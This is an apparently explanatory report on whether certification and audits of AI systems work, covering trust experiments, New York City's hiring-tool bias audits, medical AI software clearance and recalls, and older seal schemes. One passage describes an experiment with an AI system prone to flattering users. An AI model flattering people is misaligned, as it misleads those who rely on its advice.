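Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. One group had a robo-adviser, an AI system that invests on its own, and was told nothing about its quality. The second group's robo-adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, and the third group's had a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's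 preferences. The fourth group had a human adviser.

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the plain robo-adviser, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the one with the proof. People invested an average of €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020 respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues attach importance to the higher median investment with the proof (€65,000 against €50,000), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

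The study could have missed a modest effect on investment. A rough calculation from the group averages puts the certificate's effect between a €5,000 decrease and a €10,000 increase. The estimate for trust is more precise. The certificate could have raised trust by at most about an eighth of a standard deviation, whereas the label in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment raised trust in competence by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

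The wording may explain much of the difference. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate for FinBot, a robo-adviser, covered standards and processes and "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Telling people accurately what a process certificate covers may remove most of its appeal, but this is only a guess, because neither study compared the same certificate with and without the disclaimer.

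The issuer's reputation may matter too. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. (People who trust institutions may also be readier to trust AI, so the seal may not deserve the credit.)

In the robo-adviser study, a single investment result affected trust far more than a certificate or a proof did. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of the gain, a very large difference, even though everyone read that market conditions were partly responsible for the result.

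### Testing whether trust is well placed

To learn whether a certificate helps people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers need four groups, one for each combination of an accurate or inaccurate system with or without a certificate. In each group, people answer a question alone, see the system's advice and then give a final answer. The researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the system is wrong.

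The two counts have to stay separate. Suppose a certificate leads patients to follow 75% of a triage chatbot's advice instead of 60%, regardless of whether the advice is right. Over 1,000 pieces of advice, the extra reliance works out as follows:

| Chatbot | Extra right advice followed | Extra wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 135 | 15 |
| Right 60% of the time | 90 | 60 |

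In both cases, patients follow more good advice when the chatbot has a certificate, but with the worse chatbot they also follow 60 more pieces of bad advice. If some of those tell people with heart attacks to stay at home, the certificate has probably done more harm than good. A researcher who counted only the good advice would conclude that the certificate had helped in both cases.

In this design, researchers assign certificates at random, so they learn how people react to a certificate but not how useful a real one is. To estimate that, they have to combine the reaction with the assessor's pass rates. Suppose every vendor applies and a certificate adds 15 percentage points to reliance. The strict assessor from the earlier example passes 95% of sound chatbots and 20% of unsound ones, so average reliance rises by about 14 points for sound chatbots and 3 points for unsound ones. With the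 lenient assessor, who passes 80% of unsound chatbots, the rises are about 14 and 12 points. People who trust every certificate equally can therefore still choose better, but only if unsound chatbots rarely get one.

*Certified But Imperfect*, the business website OwnYourAI's summary of an academic study, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before using the system, people rated their trust at 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without, and said they would be slightly less vigilant with a certified system. After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected trust, and reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, which lowered their trust in it.

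According to OwnYourAI, the certificate led people to follow correct advice more often, particularly when the system was unreliable. The summary presents this as more appropriate reliance, but gives no figure for how often they followed incorrect advice. The result would look the same if the certificate had made people more willing to follow any advice. The account is also second-hand, so some details may be inaccurate.

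Experience quickly overrode the certificate, which is encouraging, but this may not happen with a triage chatbot. A patient might use one twice a year and never find out that its advice was wrong. The certificate's effect on first impressions could then last for years.

A study of certificates could use methods from research on related questions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge 15 cases with the help of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. They separated what participants heard about the system beforehand from how well it performed, and offered incentives to give participants a stake in their answers.

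Reliance is worth measuring directly because it can differ from stated trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that was prone to flattery. A label warning of this lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and made people a little less likely to say they would return, but it had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed them. Although the experiment tested a warning rather than a certificate, a certification badge could plausibly also change people's stated trust without changing how much they rely on a system.

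### What people say in surveys

Most survey respondents say they value labels or certification. Of the 302 Swiss participants, 81% said they would prefer a labelled AI system to an unlabelled one, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation. When asked to choose, 63% preferred the label on the high-stakes system and 22% on the low-stakes one. Tausch and colleagues cite another study, of two large survey datasets, in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or similar credentials very important in choosing a financial adviser.

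In Tausch and colleagues' own experiment, the certificate made no clear difference to trust or to the sum invested. This doesn't directly contradict the other result, because the two groups of people were different, but it gives reason to doubt that people who call a certificate important will act on it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the seals participants wanted most, those for formal verification, were also the ones they understood least.

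The largest recent survey on trust in AI also shows a gap between what people say and what they do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, more than 48,000 people took part between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% used AI intentionally with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of participants therefore used AI regularly but were unwilling to trust it. If distrust does not stop people from using AI, their saying that they would trust it more is a poor guide to whether they would use it more.

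Questions about labels also make it easy to say yes, because respondents do not have to give up a cheaper or more convenient product to get the label. The question draws attention to the label, which a busy buyer may never notice. And respondents who say they would be "more likely" to accept an AI's decision might mean much more likely or only slightly. Offering people a real choice between a certified product and a slightly cheaper uncertified one would be more informative.

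Even an accurate forecast of use would not show whether the extra use was beneficial. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people may underuse AI that would benefit them and also rely too much on deficient systems. A label that increases use helps with underuse but can worsen overreliance.

### Narrow certificates and broad readings

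The best argument for labels is that most people have no other way to judge a product. A patient with chest pain cannot run 2,995 test cases or read an audit report, but can take in a badge at a glance. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who valued not having to check security and data protection themselves. Pfeuffer's results suggest that without a label, people assume every product is middling, and so misjudge both good and bad ones.

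People may assume a label covers far more than the assessor checked. Some of the interviewees noticed that the Digital Trust Label gave no measure of accuracy, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 said that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, covered what they had expected. Yet the survey participants became more willing to use AI for diagnosis, hiring and loans after seeing the same label.

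Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which online shoppers took the WebTrust seal as a sign that a website's products were good. The seal covered only the site's business and security practices. The study called this misunderstanding the "expectation gap".

A more detailed label can raise trust without giving people evidence of how well the system works. In de Almeida and colleagues' second experiment, a label that listed the seven European requirements raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points, although the list only named principles and gave no test results to show how often the system was right.

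A label would serve patients better if it stated how often the chatbot missed emergencies, which patients it was tested on and which version was tested. Unlike a plain badge, a high error rate gives people a reason to trust a certified product less. The four-group experiment could test whether patients would look at the number and understand it.

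## Hiring tools and medical software under required assessment

Experiments with imaginary job portals show how people react to a certificate, but not whether real products improve when the law requires assessment. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and makers of medical software have long had to satisfy a regulator or obtain a European CE mark. Researchers have studied the results of both requirements, but the assessments were not assigned at random, as they were in the Gujarat trial. The studies therefore show more reliably what assessors missed than what effect the assessments had.

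### What a bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants and plays a large part in the decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

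An auditor does not count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. The employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, but must still obey other laws against discrimination.

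The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 men and 39 women. The selection rates are 30% and 26%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.26 / 0.30, or 0.87. If the tool had advanced only 33 women, the ratio would have been 0.73. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

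The impact ratio measures one kind of fairness, not whether a tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 if enough people applied, so a good result in a bias audit is not evidence that the tool works.

Even as a measure of fairness, the ratio depends on the cut-off score the auditor uses. If a tool gives scores, the law requires the auditor to count how many people in each group scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that such figures do not reflect how employers use the tools, since each employer can set its own cut-off. Changing the cut-off can change the ratio a lot. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With the cut-off at the median, the lower-scoring group has an impact ratio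 of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio is 0.66.

Combining data from different jobs can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example of the calculation seems to merge figures across positions and even across employers. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for nursing jobs. In each job, one sex has an impact ratio of 0.6. In the merged data, the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

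### Why most employers have posted nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and that only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

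The study cannot show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because some may not use automated tools and others may use tools that fall outside the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview is not covered. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, and an outsider can't tell which of them the law covers.

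Other employers may be evading the law or may never have heard of it. Some may have had an audit done but kept it private, or posted it where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law. If the tools were biased, avoiding them could reduce harm without anyone fixing them, although the people who now read the applications may be biased too.

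An employer with a bad audit has good reason to hide it, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit.

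Posted audits looked very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. These findings suggest that employers mostly publish good results, but do not prove it. Auditors' clients may not be typical, and the employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool.

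The study is good evidence about how easily applicants can find an audit. It cannot show how many tools are biased, because nobody knows how many tools are in use or what the unpublished audits found. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about tools that screen warehouse workers or cashiers.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and had 116 by November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier finding, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the combinations of the two, so it can report up to 23 ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and these were distributed at random, about 38% of audits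 with 20 ratios would contain at least one. The later collection was also much larger.

The audits detect disparities, and some employers publish them. But a low ratio in a small group may be due to chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and advances 30% of applicants. If a group has 25 applicants, there is about a 19% chance that the tool will advance five or fewer of them, which gives a ratio below 0.8. The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but it also means the results often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

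Missing information creates a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate. If the tool considered *a* known members of the group and selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the true rate lies between two extremes:

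s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool selected every one. In the example with 150 women, of whom 39 advanced, 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere between 19.5% and 44.5%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.48, although the audit would report 0.87.

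Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on these assumptions. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption is more realistic, but 28% is still high enough to make a reported pass unconvincing in many cases.

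Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the hiring tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

An audit may also contain little information about the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, that seemed to share some results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Employers that use the same tool may legally pool their data, but this makes the audit less useful to an applicant, who wants to know how the tool behaves at the company where they are applying.

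Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from consecutive years to find out whether audits lead vendors to fix their tools. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before, so they could not have shown whether a tool had improved. The reports also lacked version numbers or similar details, so if a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had fixed the tool, the applicants had changed or the auditor had chosen different data.

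Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination, which seems right. A useful study would compare how applicants to the same employers fared before and after the law took effect, and would also track applicants in a similar city without such a law, but employers do not publish the necessary data.

### How well the city checked the audits

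The New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public agencies, published an assessment of the city's enforcement in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

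Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations involved the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's. They add that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore tested whether the department could recognise a defective audit, and could not show how many employers had ignored the law.

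The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, and one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer they were complaining about. Even a working helpline would probably receive few complaints, because applicants who get no notice can't know that software rejected them.

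The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and receives few will have little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to seeking out violators without a complaint, studying why it received so few complaints, or investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

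This is the clearest evidence about detection in New York, because two teams examined the same material. It concerns the people who check the auditors, a role similar to an accreditation body's. The city may improve. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasising enforcement of existing laws.

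### Clearance and certification of medical software

A US hospital and a German hospital that buy the same X-ray software rely on different kinds of approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government regulator, decides whether the software may go on sale. Most AI devices use a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that this route can pass gaps in the evidence from one device to the next, because the older device may never have had rigorous clinical testing either.

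In Europe, the maker of a product in the lowest risk class can usually apply the CE mark on its own, while products in higher classes need a notified body's approval first. Unlike the FDA, a notified body is a third party in ISO/IEC's sense, so evidence about FDA clearance is only indirect evidence about certification. In both systems, though, the examiner mostly judges evidence the maker supplies.

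van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published research on 100 CE-marked AI products that help radiologists to read scans. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that the product worked for 64 of them. For the other 36 they found 237 papers, about half of them independent of the vendor. Most papers measured how accurately the software performed on its own. Only 18 products had research on anything further along, such as whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the software or patients received different treatment.

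A product could get a CE mark without outside review. Of the 100 products, 32 were in class I, which makers certified themselves, and 53 were in class IIa, which required a notified body. The researchers could not determine the class of the other 15. Similar products were sometimes in different classes, including software for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays.

At least 17 of the 53 products that needed a notified body, or about a third, had no peer-reviewed evidence. The 32 class I products and 15 unclassified ones could account for at most 47 of the 64 products without such evidence. The paper does not report whether products that a notified body had examined were more likely to have published evidence.

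The notified bodies may still have been right to certify these products, since they can see the makers' unpublished test results. A hospital could not check, because the evidence behind the certificates was not public. The study shows how much a buyer could learn about a certified product, but not how many of the products were faulty, because it did not test them.

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for products on sale in March 2023. They found 173, of which 66% had peer-reviewed evidence, up from 36% in 2020. Among the 85 products in both studies, the share rose from 39% to 81%. Across all products, the share with research on clinical or economic effects rose from 18% to 31%.

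Stricter assessment may have contributed. A new EU medical device regulation, which requires more clinical evidence, took effect in May 2021, between the two studies. But the 85 products had been on the market for three more years, which gave researchers more time to study them and publish. Thirteen of the original products had also dropped out because their makers had discontinued them or they were no longer on the register the researchers used. If products without evidence were more likely to drop out, the remaining ones would look better even without new publications.

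Judging from the percentages, about 45 of the 88 products that joined the list had evidence, or roughly half, compared with 36% of the whole market in 2020. But many of the 88 went on sale before the new regulation applied, so the higher share still doesn't show that the regulation made the difference. The share of papers that were independent of the vendor fell slightly, from 49% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

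### Recalls of devices the FDA had cleared

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

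Devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their records, were more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are uncommon, this odds ratio means that a recall was nearly three times as likely for these devices as for those with reported validation. This is consistent with the idea that clinical studies catch faults before a product goes on sale.

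The difference between types of company was even larger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. These companies probably also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for how many units were in use, and a faulty device with very few buyers may never be recalled.

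Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar list of 903 devices and reported more about what kind of devices they were:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a clinical study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
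| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But devices that included hardware, which can break in ways software can't, had almost six times the recall rate of software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so some of the apparent benefit of clinical studies could come from the kinds of device that had them.

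The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for device type and many other factors. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. For devices with no information about a study, the recall rate at any given time was an estimated 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

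The adjusted figures could also be too low. The statistical method pulls uncertain effects towards zero to avoid false discoveries. The model also adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after the device went on sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to more such problems, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect being studied. The true difference is probably between the raw threefold gap and the adjusted difference of about a third.

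"Clinical study" is a loose category. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, but only 4 of those 13 had reported details of the study's design. A weak study would not be expected to find many problems, so grouping weak studies with good ones probably makes clinical testing look less useful than a good study would be.

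Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because a recall can follow an injury or prevent one, and neither recall study counted injured patients. A recall means that somebody found a fault and the maker acted on it, but recalls are an incomplete record of repairs. AI companies can also fix faults with ordinary software updates, which Lee and colleagues could count only if the company labelled them recalls. At the end of their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved.

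One comparison in Ren and colleagues' data nearly addresses who should assess devices. The FDA allows accredited outside reviewers to examine some lower-risk devices in its place, which resembles the European system. The recall rate was 5.5% for devices eligible for outside review and 4.1% for the rest. After adjustment, the ineligible devices had the higher estimated risk, but the interval was so wide that either group could be safer. The comparison also includes all eligible devices, whether or not an outside reviewer examined them. It therefore cannot show whether outside reviewers are better or worse than the regulator.

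### A public audit that named companies

Unlike these studies, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured the error rates of the same products before and after an outside assessment. The products guessed a person's gender from a photograph. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and published the results under the companies' names. It showed that the products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin. The products are long out of date, but few other studies have made this kind of before-and-after comparison.

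Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again and found that each product's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, so at least one of the original products must have been wrong about more than 30% of these women.

The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named:

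| Product | Error rate, all faces | Error rate, darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that Amazon's and Kairos's products were much less accurate than the new versions from the three companies named in the earlier audit. Amazon's product failed on nearly a third of darker-skinned women, which a customer would not have guessed from its overall error rate.

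The audit clearly detected a fault, because the testers could compare each guess with a known answer. The evidence that it caused the repair is good but not conclusive. Within months, three competing companies all improved on the weakness the audit had exposed, which would be unlikely if the publicity had played no part. But there are no earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The three companies named were also not chosen at random, and they may already have been working on the problem.

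The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so companies that knew what kind of pictures to expect could have improved more on the test than in everyday use. And the study measured errors rather than harm, which would depend on how customers used the software.

Gender Shades was an independent audit, not a certification. The companies did not hire the auditors, choose the test or decide whether to publish the results, so they could not withhold a bad one. The audit also named the companies that could retrain the software. Local Law 144 instead requires employers to publish results, and most employers lease their tools from a vendor. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool or look for another, but usually only the vendor can fix the original, and the law doesn't require the vendor to do anything.

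## What older certification schemes achieved

AI certification is new, so the long-run evidence comes from schemes that certified websites, factories, medical devices and company computer networks. In most of these schemes, companies chose whether to seek a certificate, or at least where to seek one. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of certification from the characteristics of the companies that applied.

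### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified how sites handled personal data. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seal reliably identified safe sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine.

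| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Certified sites tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail the tests, but the gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Giving an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah, led to 485 emails a week.

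Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and was paid by the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. A bad site therefore had a lot to gain from the seal and little reason to fear rejection, like the unsound chatbots drawn to a lenient assessor in the earlier example.

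The seal's scope was also narrow. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails sites could send or ban them from offering spyware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That makes the comparison a fair measure of how useful the seal was to them. But some of the 50 bad sites may have followed all of TRUSTe's rules.

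TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true and Edelman's findings could still hold, because a certifier can improve every applicant and still certify a worse group than average if the applicants started out bad enough. TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous looked weaker after the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), approved a settlement over allegations that the company had skipped promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

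BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, though this could be due to chance, since a random group of 287 uncertified sites would contain three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies, and none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006, TRUSTe had 1,554 members, and 3.4% of them failed. That rate is lower than the 5.4% because it covers less popular sites too. Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. Still, a hospital that trusts a new AI certificate because its first holders are well-known companies could make the same mistake as TRUSTe's later users.

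Payment may attract the wrong applicants elsewhere too. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) also found that sites in search engines' advertisements tended to be less safe than those in the ordinary results.

### Management standards

Research on ISO's management standards is more favourable to certification. It is relevant to AI because auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 also examine how a company runs itself.

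Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied with the law better than they would have without certification. Their companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties, which make the result more surprising.

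Certified factories may fail fewer inspections because well-run factories are more likely to seek certification. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 factories, 300 have careful managers and fail 5% of their inspections, while the other 700 fail 15%. If 60% of the careful factories and 10% of the others get certificates, the certified group will fail 7.8% of inspections and the uncertified group 13.4%. Certification would appear to cut failures by about 40% even if it had no effect.

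Potoski and Prakash dealt with this partly by accounting for each facility's past compliance, so that they were not simply comparing good records with bad ones. They also addressed the possibility that a facility's compliance affects its decision to join. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching instead: they estimated how likely each company was to adopt ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it.

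These methods can remove differences that appear in the data but may miss others. If a new manager cleans up a factory and applies for a certificate in the same year, the certificate may get credit for the manager's work.

Among the nearly 1,000 California companies in Levine and Toffel's sample, those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. This result is the easiest to explain without assuming the standard helped, since a company that expects to close has little reason to pay for a certificate. Survival also does not show that a company's products are good.

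The environmental results are better evidence because emissions and breaches of the law matter in themselves, but other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results. A hospital could take this research as mild support for ISO/IEC 42001, though a review of a vendor's procedures is much less directly connected to missed heart attacks than an environmental audit is to a factory's emissions.

### Devices approved first in Europe or in America

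Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, compared medical devices assessed under the European and American systems. According to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*, they followed 309 new devices for the heart, the skeleton and the nervous system that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. American regulators also approved 206 of these devices, 63% of which were approved in Europe first.

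According to the summary in the orthopaedic journal JBJS (2016), devices approved first in the EU were nearly three times as likely to have a safety alert or recall as those approved first in the United States. European makers of high-risk devices chose and paid a notified body, while the FDA approved devices in the United States. The difference could suggest that a public regulator is the better assessor.

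The study can't establish that, because the two systems also required different evidence and makers could choose where to apply first. A maker with little evidence had good reason to start where approval was easier, so part of the gap probably reflects which devices were submitted to each system. A surgeon can still use the order of approval as a warning, whatever the reason for it. But the reason matters a great deal to a government designing an assessment body, because copying the FDA's structure would not bring in the same applicants.

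Some doctors may already have discounted the European mark. A researcher quoted in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* said that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending a device. They could do this only if the results were published, and JBJS notes that fewer than half of the approved devices that counted as major innovations had published trial results. Stricter assessment does not have to be slower. Approval for orthopaedic devices took less time in the United States than in Europe.

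### What factory inspectors find

Big clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers to check for problems such as unsafe buildings or unpaid overtime. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, asked whether the findings depend on who does the checking. In a later summary of the study, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) report that they analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

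- The team included someone who had audited that supplier before.
- The team had less experience or training.
- Everyone on the team was a man.
- The supplier paid for the audit, instead of the brand that bought its goods.

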